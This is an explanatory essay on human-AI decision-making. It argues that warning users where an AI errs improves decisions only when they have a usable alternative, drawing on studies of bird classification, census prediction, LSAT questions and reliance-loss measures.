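# Why knowing where an AI errs does not help when humans are also weak there

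## What it means to know where an AI errs

Doctors, judges, loan officers and hobbyists make decisions with advice from AI systems that do well on most cases and badly on some. Researchers have tried to improve those decisions by teaching users which cases the system gets wrong. Suppose a birdwatcher sorts photographs by species with an AI's help, and its developers correctly tell her that it often confuses Cactus Wrens with House Wrens. When the AI labels a bird a House Wren, she remembers the warning and has good reason to doubt the label. But she cannot tell the two species apart either, so she still does not know which wren she is looking at.

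The wrens come from a bird-classification experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The paper concludes that the benefit of such warnings depends partly on whether people can correct the output once they know it is wrong.

### Accepting and overriding

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe the setting as a repeating cycle. The AI recommends an answer for a case, the person decides, and a reward follows, based on whether the decision was right and how much time or other resources it took. In their medical example, a classifier advises a doctor on whether to place a patient in an expensive outpatient programme, and the doctor accepts the recommendation or overrides it. *Overriding* means replacing the AI's answer with one's own, as when the birdwatcher deletes "House Wren" and types "Cactus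 Wren".

Advice can also shift a person's judgment partway toward the AI's answer. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore list three choices: ignore the AI, use its answer as it stands, or collaborate with it. Their method handles only the first two. This simplification keeps experiments manageable, but it means that a user who distrusts the AI has to come up with her own answer.

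### Failure regions and error knowledge

A *failure region* is a describable group of cases on which the AI is much less accurate than usual. Cabrera and colleagues created two failure regions by scripting the AI's answers. Each participant saw the AI correctly label 19 of 20 ordinary bird photographs (95%), but only two of five wrens (40%) and one of five woodpeckers (20%).

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose two measures for deciding whether a group is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of the AI's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. The scripted bird AI made eight errors in 30 photographs, including three on the five photographs of wrens, so the wrens have a coverage of 3/8 and an error ratio of 3/2. Stringham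 and colleagues treat a ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as enough to make a group worth teaching, but say a lower threshold might suit a field like medical diagnosis.

Errors fall into groups less neatly in real systems than in scripted ones. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one needs and looked for groups above that threshold. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, they found five, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found one, with 11.2% of its errors. (They set aside one skill on which accuracy was zero.) A warning about that group would not cover most of GPT-4o's errors, which were scattered outside it, although sorting the problems another way might capture more of them.

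*Error knowledge* is a user's correct belief about where the failure regions lie, such as the birdwatcher's belief about wrens. Bansal and colleagues formalise the idea with two functions. The AI's error boundary, *f*, takes a case and the AI's answer to it, and returns true if the answer is right and false otherwise. The user's mental model, *m*, takes the features of the case that she can see, and returns true if she trusts the AI on it and false otherwise. The better *m* matches *f*, the more error knowledge she has. A perfect match is often impossible because the AI usually gets some cases in a failure region right. Even the scripted AI got two wrens in five right, and a user who knows that rate still can't tell which answers are correct.

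### Team accuracy, complementarity and shared difficulty

*Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's help. *Complementarity* means that team accuracy is higher than the accuracy of either the person or the AI alone. The scripted AI was right on 22 of the 30 photographs. If the birdwatcher would get 20 right alone and gets 24 right with its help, team accuracy is 80% and the pair is complementary. If she gets 21 right with its help, the AI has helped her, but she would have done better by accepting all its labels.

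*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people with AI help did better on average than people without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. All the human-AI teams in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which reports experiments with more than 1,500 participants, did achieve complementarity, meaning that they outperformed both the person and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity for a given task and dataset, so a team may have it on one set of photographs but not another.

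*Shared difficulty* is the tendency of people and the AI to do badly on the same cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 3,957 questions about topics such as facts, deception and unsafe plans, taking the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The human answer was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. But the human answer was right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% (calculated from the other figures) of those it got right. The researchers chose tasks on which models still make many mistakes, so these results describe hard material.

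*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that human and language-model errors are positively correlated, quite strongly in forecasting and more modestly in predicting the results of social-science studies. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports almost no overlap between human and AI errors on a dataset called Hidden Agenda. The overlap depends on the people, the system and the task, so it has to be measured for each combination.

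### How users learn about errors

A developer can tell users how accurate the AI is for a subgroup, as Cabrera and colleagues did with notices such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Users can also learn from worked examples with feedback. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), people answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared two contrasting cases and wrote themselves a rule. A third method is to display a confidence score with each answer. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) expressed this score as the number of times out of ten that the model is correct on similar cases.

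The methods leave different amounts of work to the user. A confidence score comes with each case, but a user who learns a rule in a lesson has to remember it and work out which cases it applies to.

### Four steps to a better decision

Error knowledge improves a decision only if the user gets through all of the following:

1. knowing that a failure region exists;
2. recognising that the present case lies in it;
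3. distrusting the AI's answer;
4. producing a better answer.

People can go wrong at any stage of learning where an AI errs. The 2021 worked-examples study used an artificially simple AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, yet only 25 of 50 participants wrote down the right lessons. Some wrote rules that were far too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when the true group was musicians.

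Users can know the right rule and still apply it to the wrong cases. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people a language model's strengths and weaknesses, then asked them whether they would use it for specific exam questions. On questions of general fact, their accuracy at anticipating the model's failures rose from 13% to 87%. On questions about machine learning, it fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people matched those questions to descriptions that did not clearly fit.

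People may know where an AI errs and still not distrust it there. In the 2021 study, even the participants with accurate rules often did not follow them. They could hand a question to the AI without seeing its answer, but the answers to those questions scored only 53 out of 100 on average, even though the AI was perfect on its good topics.

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest early evidence that people can distrust an AI's answer without being able to produce a better one. They asked 72 crowdworkers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When shown the AI's confidence score, people relied on the AI more where it was confident and seemed to trust it somewhat less where it was close to guessing, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve. The low-confidence cases were harder for them too, and they were less accurate than the AI at every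 level of confidence, including the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the "error boundaries" of the people and the AI largely coincided. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but a large one seems unlikely given the comparison of human and AI accuracy.

Two studies that used the same exam questions suggest that people can learn when to avoid an AI without their team becoming more accurate. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues taught people rules about when to rely on GPT-3.5-turbo, but team accuracy on the questions did not rise. The same method did help people spot traffic lights in noisy images, by 5.2%. Stringham and colleagues reused the questions and the taught descriptions in the 20-person study above, but measured only whether people could tell when to avoid the AI, and 18 of the 20 improved. Their explanation is that a person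 can rightly decide against using a language model and then be unable to solve the problem alone. They call how to guide such a person an open challenge.

This explanation is plausible, though the two studies do not prove it. Stringham and colleagues recruited doctoral students and their friends, and showed them the same questions before and after the lesson. The researchers also suspect that the descriptions they taught were inaccurate. They propose replacing team accuracy with their own measure, which seems right for testing teaching, but people affected by a decision will still care whether it was correct.

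Suppose the teaching succeeds, so that the user knows about the failure region, recognises that a case falls within it and rightly distrusts the AI's answer. She may still be unable to do better than accept that answer.

Bansal and colleagues assumed the opposite in their experiments, where people had to learn the AI's error boundary but could correct its errors without difficulty. Players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and could press a "compute" button that supplied the correct answer for a payoff of zero. The button deliberately removed the need for human skill, which made knowing where Marvin erred as useful as it could be, whereas the birdwatcher has no button that supplies the correct answer.

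### Usable alternatives

She needs a *usable alternative*, meaning an option available to her in time that, after accounting for its drawbacks, has a better expected result than accepting the AI's answer. It has to beat the AI's record inside the failure region, so for the wrens the figure to beat is 40%, not 95%.

A person who knows where an AI errs can replace its answer there with their own, which is the obvious choice, but improving on the AI does not always take skill. If the AI mislabels three wrens in five, always by confusing the same two species, then swapping its label every time is right three times in five instead of two. Knowing where the AI errs is enough to improve the result in this case. Swapping stops helping once the AI is right more often than not, and it helps much less when there are many other possible answers.

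She can also *abstain* on a case, either by giving no answer or by taking a safe default, such as filing the photograph under "wren, species unknown".

Someone else may be able to judge a case that the user cannot. In *escalation*, the user hands a single case to a more able or more senior person, as when she emails the photograph to an ornithologist. In *deferral*, a system routes cases to a person or expert by a set or learned rule. For example, the software sends every suspected wren to the ornithologist and never asks the user. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag point out that legal and accountability rules may forbid a machine to make the final decision in high-stakes work. This limits the form of deferral in which an algorithm decides case by case whether the person or the AI gives the answer.

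A *second opinion* is another judgment on the same case, from a person or another model. A fellow birdwatcher or a different classifier could give one, though either may have just as much trouble telling the wrens apart. New evidence adds information about the case. A recording of the bird's song might identify the bird when the photograph cannot, and the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example may know whether a patient takes the prescribed medication, which the electronic record can lack.

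Whether any of these is usable depends as much on the circumstances as on which kind it is. An ornithologist who replies next month can't help with a label due tonight, and a recording is of little use if the bird has gone.

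## When distrusting the AI leads to a better decision

### What information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves a person's decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for going without one in the rain, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and nothing otherwise, so she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. Suppose she thinks the chance is 50%. If she then reads a forecast of 80%, she learns something true, but she would have taken the umbrella anyway. If the forecast is 20%, she leaves the umbrella at home, and her expected loss is 20 points instead of 40.

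Stanford's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states that information has no value "if you will not change your decision" and that free information cannot make a person worse off. The second claim is true of someone who uses information well, since she can always ignore it, but real people can misuse what they learn. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the effect of AI advice into the most it could add to what the person already knows, which is never negative, and a "behavioral penalty" for using it badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the possible gain.

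The same reasoning applies to error knowledge. For a failure region R, its value is:

> value = P(R) × [expected payoff of the best available action in R − expected payoff of what the user would have done anyway]

P(R) is the share of cases that fall in the region R, so a warning about a rare kind of case has little value even if the AI performs very badly on it. The best available action is whichever of the user's options has the highest expected net payoff in R, and accepting the AI's answer is one of those options. "What the user would have done anyway" usually means accepting the AI's answer. But a birdwatcher who already ignores the AI on wrens gains nothing from a warning about wrens.

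The formula leaves out cases outside R because she treats them as she did before. If the lesson also persuades a habitual sceptic to accept the AI's answers elsewhere, the same calculation for those cases gives a second amount to add. The formula also assumes that she recognises every case in R. If she recognises only half of them, and those are typical of R, she gets half the value.

The payoff can be money, health or one point per right answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares several standard measures of information's value, including the rise in expected utility and the most a person should pay for the information. Its main result is that these two measures always rank information in the same order across different decisions only if the decision-maker is risk-neutral. The example below counts right answers, which implies risk neutrality, so the choice of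 measure does not affect it. The choice could matter to a doctor who would give up some average accuracy to avoid a rare disaster.

### One thousand questions

Suppose a user has to answer 1,000 five-option questions, 200 of which fall in R. The AI is 95% accurate on the other 800 questions and 40% accurate on the 200 in R. If she accepts all its answers, she gets 760 + 80 = 840 right, or 84%.

Now she learns exactly where R is and overrides the AI on all 200 questions. The result depends on how accurate she is there:

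| Her accuracy in R | Right answers in R | Right answers in total | Change from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 900 (90%) | +6 points |
| 40% | 80 | 840 (84%) | none |
| 30% | 60 | 820 (82%) | −2 points |

At 70%, the formula gives 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.06, which is the gain of six points. At 40%, the two payoffs are equal, so the value is zero. The value is also zero at 30%, because her best action is still to accept the AI's answers. The two points she loses by overriding are a penalty of the kind Amin and colleagues describe, because she had correct information but acted on it wrongly.

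In all three rows, she correctly believes that any answer the AI gives in R is more likely to be wrong than right. But on a five-option question, the AI's 40% chance of being right is twice that of a random guess. If she knows nothing about the question herself, the AI's answer is still her best choice.

### Distrusting and overriding

Distrust is an attitude, distinct from the act of overriding a machine. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) likewise treats trust as an attitude that affects how much people rely on a machine. Whether a user should override depends on her own ability as well as the machine's. This comparison goes back to Lee and Moray (1994). They found that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in it, according to *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016).

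Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turn the comparison into a threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case herself costs the user λ points in time and effort. If the AI's answer has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average. If she would be right with probability *a*, solving the case earns *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

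> *p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the values in the main experiments, the threshold is 25 points below the user's own accuracy. In the example above, a user who is 70% accurate in R should still override the AI, since its 40% accuracy is below her threshold of 45%. A user who is 60% accurate should accept the AI's answer, even though she is right more often than the AI, because the extra right answers don't justify the effort.

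The model assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case, which rules out cases that are hard for both the person and the AI. Suppose a user is right on 80% of questions overall but only 40% of those in R. If she applied the 80% figure to every question, she would override any answer with less than a 55% chance of being right, including all the AI's answers in R. Using her true accuracy in R lowers the threshold there to 15%, so she should accept them all.

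Bansal and colleagues also used the model to train classifiers for the team's payoff instead of for accuracy, assuming that the person takes over when the AI is unsure. In their main experiments, the simulated person was always right. On a dataset of credit applications, one retrained classifier's accuracy fell from about 73% to 48%, while the team's expected payoff rose from 0.487 to 0.500. A person who is always right would earn 0.5 by solving every case alone, so the retrained classifier seems to have added almost nothing. A person who was right 60% of the time would earn −0.3 by solving every case, compared with about 0.46 for accepting every answer from the original classifier. Developers can set a lower human accuracy in the method, but the same figure applies to every case.

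*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) shows that people can come to distrust an AI more without making better decisions. The researchers gave about 400 crowdworkers two difficult questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the advice right half the time. Some participants saw only the advice, and others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the argument.

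Highlighting led people to decline more bad advice. When the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, they declined it 62% of the time, compared with 44% for plain advice. Highlighting may also have led them to follow less good advice (52% of the time, down from 66%), though that drop could be due to chance. The disclaimer had the best results, with more people following good advice and more declining bad advice. But none of the three changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

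Part of the reason lies in what counts as success. Bo and colleagues score a person as relying correctly on herself if she declines wrong advice, even if her own answer is also wrong. They defend this on the ground that she may learn more by working on the problem herself, which is reasonable for a student. For anyone who has to live with the decision, swapping one wrong answer for another is no improvement. (With two questions per person, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.)

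### When reversing the answer works

Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other. Suppose the 200 questions in R had two options each and the AI were right on 20% of them. A user who accepted all its answers would get 40 right, but reversing them all would give 160, even if the user understood none of the questions. Some tasks in which people check an AI's verdicts also involve yes-or-no questions.

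In a region where each question has only two possible answers, an AI that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the user knows which she has, because she can reverse the less accurate AI's answers. An AI that is right half the time is the least useful, since neither accepting nor reversing its answers does better than tossing a coin.

Adding options quickly removes this advantage. If a question has *k* options and the AI is right with probability *p*, a user who rejects its answer and picks at random from the rest is right with probability (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). For the five-option questions in R, that is 0.6/4 = 15%, so she would get 30 right instead of the 80 she would get by accepting the AI's answers. Rejecting the AI's answer and guessing beats accepting it only if *p* is below 1/*k*, which is 20% here, so the AI would have to do worse than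 chance. Even if the AI were always wrong, she would still have to choose among the other four options, and by guessing she would be right only a quarter of the time. She can do better if the AI's errors follow a pattern, such as always confusing the same two species of wren.

Reversing the AI's answers also depends on a reliable estimate of its accuracy in the region. An AI that is right half the time has about a 19% chance of getting at most one of five test cases right. A developer who had tested only those five cases might tell users to reverse its answers, and they would gain nothing.

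### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, the user who is 30% accurate in R and accepts all 200 of the AI's answers has relied on it too much 120 times. But she had no better option, since nobody could have told her in advance which 120 were wrong.

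Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a definition of reliance that avoids this problem. They imagine that a person forms her own answer, sees the AI's, and then chooses between the two. Her *reliance level* is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. They compare her score with the score an ideally rational person could achieve.

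The comparison uses two scores:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own answer.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right given what she sees, and picks the better one every time.

The gap between the benchmark and the score of a fixed policy is the most a user can gain by choosing between her own answer and the AI's. She can fall short of the benchmark by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, or by accepting its answers on the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. To separate the two, they calculate the best score a rational person could get while relying on the AI as often as the user does. The drop from the benchmark to that score is reliance loss, and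 the further drop to the user's actual score is discrimination loss.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 questions, 60 about history and 40 about law. On history, the AI is right on 30 and she is right on 10. On law, the AI is right on 10 and she is right on 20. Always following the AI gives 40 right answers and always keeping her own answer gives 30, so the baseline is 40. If the topic is the only useful clue, she does best by following the AI on history and keeping her own answers on law, which gives 50.

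One user accepts all 100 of the AI's answers and scores 40. She loses ten points, all of them reliance loss, because she relied on the AI too much. Another user accepts 60 answers, the ideal number, but chooses them at random, so she can expect to score 36. Her reliance loss is zero, but her discrimination loss is 14 points, and she would have done better to accept every answer. Rejecting the right number of answers did not help her because she rejected the wrong ones.

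Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI was so much better than people at this task that even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. The benchmark estimate was also generous, because it assumed that a rational person could have known the pattern in the collected data in advance. Since even that person could gain so little from people's own answers, teaching people when to override the AI could not have helped much.

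In the LSAT experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by contrast, people did achieve complementarity, but they captured only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the AI somewhat too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but this explained very little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The generous benchmark probably exaggerates that loss, although Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

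In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first apparently brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them tell which of the AI's predictions to accept.

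Guo and colleagues point out that, under the framework, if the user and the AI are both so weak in a region that neither answer carries any information about the truth, every reliance level from 0% to 100% has about the same expected payoff. A study that measured only how often people accepted the AI's answers might report serious over-reliance there, even though correcting it would barely change the payoff.

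The method allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it leaves out any gain from combining the two judgments. It also leaves out the option of giving no answer, which has its own drawbacks. Guo and colleagues also note that discrimination loss has two possible causes, since a person can misjudge the AI's chance of being right or her own. Knowing where the AI errs can help only with her judgment of the AI.

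### Single cases the user can solve

The thousand-question example gives the user and the AI one accuracy each for all of R. Someone could object that these averages hide individual cases that the user knows she can solve. For example, she might be bad at identifying most wrens but recognize Cactus Wrens because she grew up with them in the garden.

This objection is correct, and the gain can be worthwhile. Suppose the user and the AI are each 40% accurate on the 200 questions in R, but 50 of those questions concern a subject she knows well. She gets 45 of the 50 right, and the AI gets 20. If she overrides the AI on those 50 and accepts its other answers, she gets 25 more questions right, and overall accuracy rises from 84% to 86.5%. Overriding the AI throughout R would have gained her nothing. The formula still holds, but she has to apply it to the 50 questions instead of the whole region.

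The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues includes measures for this purpose. One calculates how much a perfectly rational person who has a set of decisions, such as the AI's answers, could gain by also using other information, such as the user's own answers. If the gain is close to zero, the user's answers add almost nothing useful to the AI's. Another measure does this calculation for one particular instance of the information. In the umbrella example, it would give the value of knowing that today's temperature is 21°C, rather than the average value of having a thermometer. Both measures give upper limits, and a real user may gain much less.

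She needs a way to recognise the 50 questions. If she overrides the AI on 50 questions chosen at random from R, she can expect no gain. In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have scored 62.1% if they had followed their own answer or the advice, whichever was right, on each question. So people were sometimes right when the advice was wrong, but they could not identify those cases well enough to beat the score of about 50% they would have got by accepting all the advice.

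Software may be able to help people decide when to trust the AI. *Who Should I Trust (2023)* describes a method that builds an approximate model of how a person makes decisions, lets her correct the model's rules, and uses the model to estimate her chance of being right on each case. People who received help based on both this estimate and the AI's chance of being right trusted the AI more appropriately than people who saw the usual display of AI confidence. However, the method needs a record of the person's decisions or rules, and its estimate can only be as good as the model.

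### Users who misjudge their own accuracy

Another objection is that the user may be unable to make the comparison. She may have learned exactly how often the AI errs in R but have no idea how often she does.

People seem to act on how confident they feel. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied how much operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant used its automatic controllers. A model based on their trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. This is a problem if the confidence is misplaced. Bo and colleagues found that on the LSAT questions, people's confidence in their answers rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than after they made the right one. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports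 three studies on whether people's self-confidence matches their correctness and how this affects their reliance on AI. The researchers tested ways to improve the match and found both benefits and limitations when they used them in AI-assisted decisions.

When a user misjudges whether she or the AI is more accurate, the accuracy she loses by choosing wrongly grows with the true gap between them, whichever is better. In the thousand-question example, a user who is 38% accurate in R, close to the AI's accuracy, but thinks she is 60% accurate will override when she should accept, and lose only 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percentage points. A user who is 70% accurate but thinks she is 30% accurate will accept when she should override, and forgo six percentage points.

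Those are also the easiest gaps to measure. A hospital or an employer can test its staff on past cases from R with known answers, then tell them their scores and the AI's accuracy. With 50 test questions, the margin of error on a person's score is about 14 percentage points either way. A test of that size can distinguish someone who is 70% accurate from an AI that is 40% accurate, but it can't distinguish someone who is 45% accurate from the same AI.

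## Recognising an AI error and being able to correct it

Several groups of researchers have told or taught people where an AI fails and then measured their decisions. Some found a clear benefit and others found none, partly because the experiments differed in what participants could do once they stopped trusting the AI.

### A game with a guaranteed way out

In the assembly-line game with Marvin, Bansal and colleagues randomly generated the rule that determined which objects were defective, and did not expect anyone to learn it. Players could get a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong and pressing the "compute" button for those.

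People can learn where an AI errs. The researchers hired 25 crowdworkers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam. Over the rounds, the remaining players' earnings moved closer to those of an ideal player who knew exactly where Marvin erred. One player faced a Marvin that always failed on small circles. She first overrode it only on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour made no difference. Players did better when a single condition, such as "red and square", described Marvin's failures than when it took two. They generally did worse when the objects had more features.

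The payoffs made this knowledge valuable. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average. Pressing the button earns zero, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is below 80%. On a kind of object where Marvin is right 60% of the time, for example, accepting loses 4 cents on average.

Suppose the player instead had to give her own answer when she pressed the button, at the same stakes. Since she knows nothing about defects, she would be right about half the time and lose an average of 6 cents per object. She would do better to accept Marvin's answer, even if she knew exactly how unreliable it was. (She could have reversed Marvin's answer on objects it always got wrong, but the game did not allow this.) So the experiment is good evidence that people can learn an error boundary, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain in a job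 that has no such button.

### Confidence scores without new information

In Zhang and colleagues' study, when the AI was unsure whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, participants could rely only on their own reading of the same census record.

To help participants predict well, the researchers gave them a training task, paid them 5 cents for each right prediction and took 2 cents for each wrong one. Each record listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and showed how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. In half the conditions, participants saw the AI's prediction before deciding. In the other half, they had to choose whether to delegate the case without seeing the AI's prediction, which is a stricter test of trust.

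Half the participants could also see marital status, the most important attribute in the researchers' analysis, while the AI could not. The researchers trained a second model without it and told these participants about the difference. The advantage was small, since the model was 84% accurate with marital status and 83% accurate without it, so the other attributes must have carried most of the same information. The figures beside each attribute also came from the AI's own training data. Participants therefore had very little information that could have helped them recognise when the AI was wrong.

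Reversing the AI's answers would not have helped, even though the task was yes-or-no. The confidence score was the model's probability for the likelier outcome, so it could not fall below 50%, and the researchers checked that the scores closely matched how often the AI was right. Even its least confident answers were therefore at least as likely to be right as wrong. Participants could gain from distrusting those answers only if they were more accurate than the AI on those cases, and on average they were not. They could therefore get better at judging when to trust the AI without becoming more accurate themselves.

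### Warnings about birds, satellite images and reviews

Cabrera and colleagues tested warnings on three tasks in which people's own abilities varied widely. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw the AI's answers with a warning on every case in a failure region. They recruited 225 crowdworkers, 25 for each combination of task and condition, and excluded 16, mostly for failing an attention check.

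The scripted AI was as accurate in the other two tasks as it was on the birds. It was correct on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, 40% of the five cases in one failure region, and 20% of the five in the other.

| Task | Region with 40% AI accuracy | Region with 20% AI accuracy | Effect of adding warnings inside the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ten species) | Wrens | Woodpeckers | Higher accuracy on woodpeckers, no significant change on wrens |
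| Satellite images (ten types) | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant change |
| Hotel reviews (truthful or deceptive) | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | No significant change |

The warnings clearly helped only with woodpeckers. On these birds, people who worked alone and people who had warnings both did significantly better than people who had only the AI's answers. It seems participants could often tell a Red-bellied from a Red-headed Woodpecker by themselves, but believed the AI when it gave the wrong label. The warning helped because they could return to their own better answer.

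They may also have used a shortcut. In tasks with many possible answers, the warnings were statements such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". Anyone who took that literally could swap the label and be right on 80% of the woodpeckers without looking closely at them.

The three conditions did not differ significantly on wrens. Wrens may have been too hard for the participants, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The AI was right on two wrens in five and only one woodpecker in five, so participants had less to gain from correcting it on wrens. Swapping every label would have added one right answer per five wrens, compared with three per five woodpeckers. Each participant also saw only five wrens, so a single answer changed their score by 20 percentage points. With about 25 people in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

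The warnings also made no significant difference with the satellite images, but for almost the opposite reason. People were about 90% accurate without help, far better than the AI in either failure region. Cabrera and colleagues believe that participants spotted and fixed the AI's errors there without prompting, so the warnings added little.

The hotel review results are harder to explain by people's lack of a better answer. People who worked alone were right on only 56% of the reviews, but there were only two possible verdicts, so a participant who read that the AI was 20% accurate on a type of review could have reversed its verdict and been right 80% of the time. If she had reversed the AI's verdicts in both failure regions and accepted the rest, she would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Even with the warnings, participants averaged less than the 73% they would have scored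 by accepting every AI verdict.

Participants in this task had a usable alternative and enough information to find it, yet the warnings did not significantly improve their accuracy in the failure regions. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings were not "actionable" enough, and that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still weren't sure whether to override it. An explicit instruction to choose the opposite verdict might have worked better. Some participants may have learned to do this as they went along, since accuracy in the group with warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points per review. However, the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory, and it covers all the reviews, not just those in the failure regions.

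### Gains outside the failure region

Cabrera and colleagues had expected the warnings to work mainly by helping people correct the AI. They report that the warnings more consistently increased people's reliance on the AI in ordinary cases, which carried no warning.

This benefit requires no skill in the failure region. Suppose a participant is right on 56% of hotel reviews by herself, and accepting the AI's verdict on an ordinary review raises her chance of being right to 95%. If the warnings persuade her to accept it on five more ordinary reviews, she can expect to get about two more right, even if she still doesn't know how to judge the short ones. A birdwatcher who can't identify wrens could also benefit from learning that the AI's errors are mostly about wrens, provided she had been doubting its other labels too.

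Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more reliable once people know that its errors fall into a few predictable groups. If so, this affected participants' behaviour but not their stated opinions of the AI. Those who saw warnings did not rate it as significantly more trustworthy or helpful than those who didn't, and they were no more inclined to use it again.

The statistical evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's discussion implies. The significant differences on ordinary cases were between people who had the AI and people who worked alone. On hotel reviews, the AI's answers raised accuracy on these cases by about 14 percentage points without warnings and 21 with them (taking the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals), but the seven-point difference was not significant. The same calculation gives a difference of about one point on satellite images, and on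 birds, people with and without warnings did not differ significantly either.

The design may also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate, but its true accuracy over the 30 cases was 73%. People without warnings met far more errors than they expected and had no explanation, which might have put them off the AI altogether. The researchers argue that the mismatch should not affect the comparison because it was the same in every condition. But one group learned from the warnings where the extra errors were, so a developer who states an AI's true accuracy may see a smaller benefit from warnings.

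A team can also become more accurate because people rely more on the AI, even if they are no better at recognising its errors. Zhang and colleagues make this point about Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, in which the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate. Accuracy figures and explanations all led people to accept more of the AI's predictions, including wrong ones, yet their accuracy still rose. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them accept more of its predictions will improve their accuracy.

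### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues worked with real AI systems and designed a teaching method that accounts for people's abilities. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people would have got more answers right by relying on the AI either more or less than they did. Each lesson describes one group, shows how accurate people and the AI are on it, and recommends using or ignoring the AI.

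The algorithm keeps a group of cases only if following the recommendation would have reduced people's errors by a minimum amount. This minimum matters because the method labels a case "use the AI" only if the AI was right and the person was wrong. When both were wrong, the label is "ignore the AI", even though ignoring it gains nothing. Without a minimum gain, the method could recommend overriding the AI on a whole group of cases that neither people nor the AI could solve.

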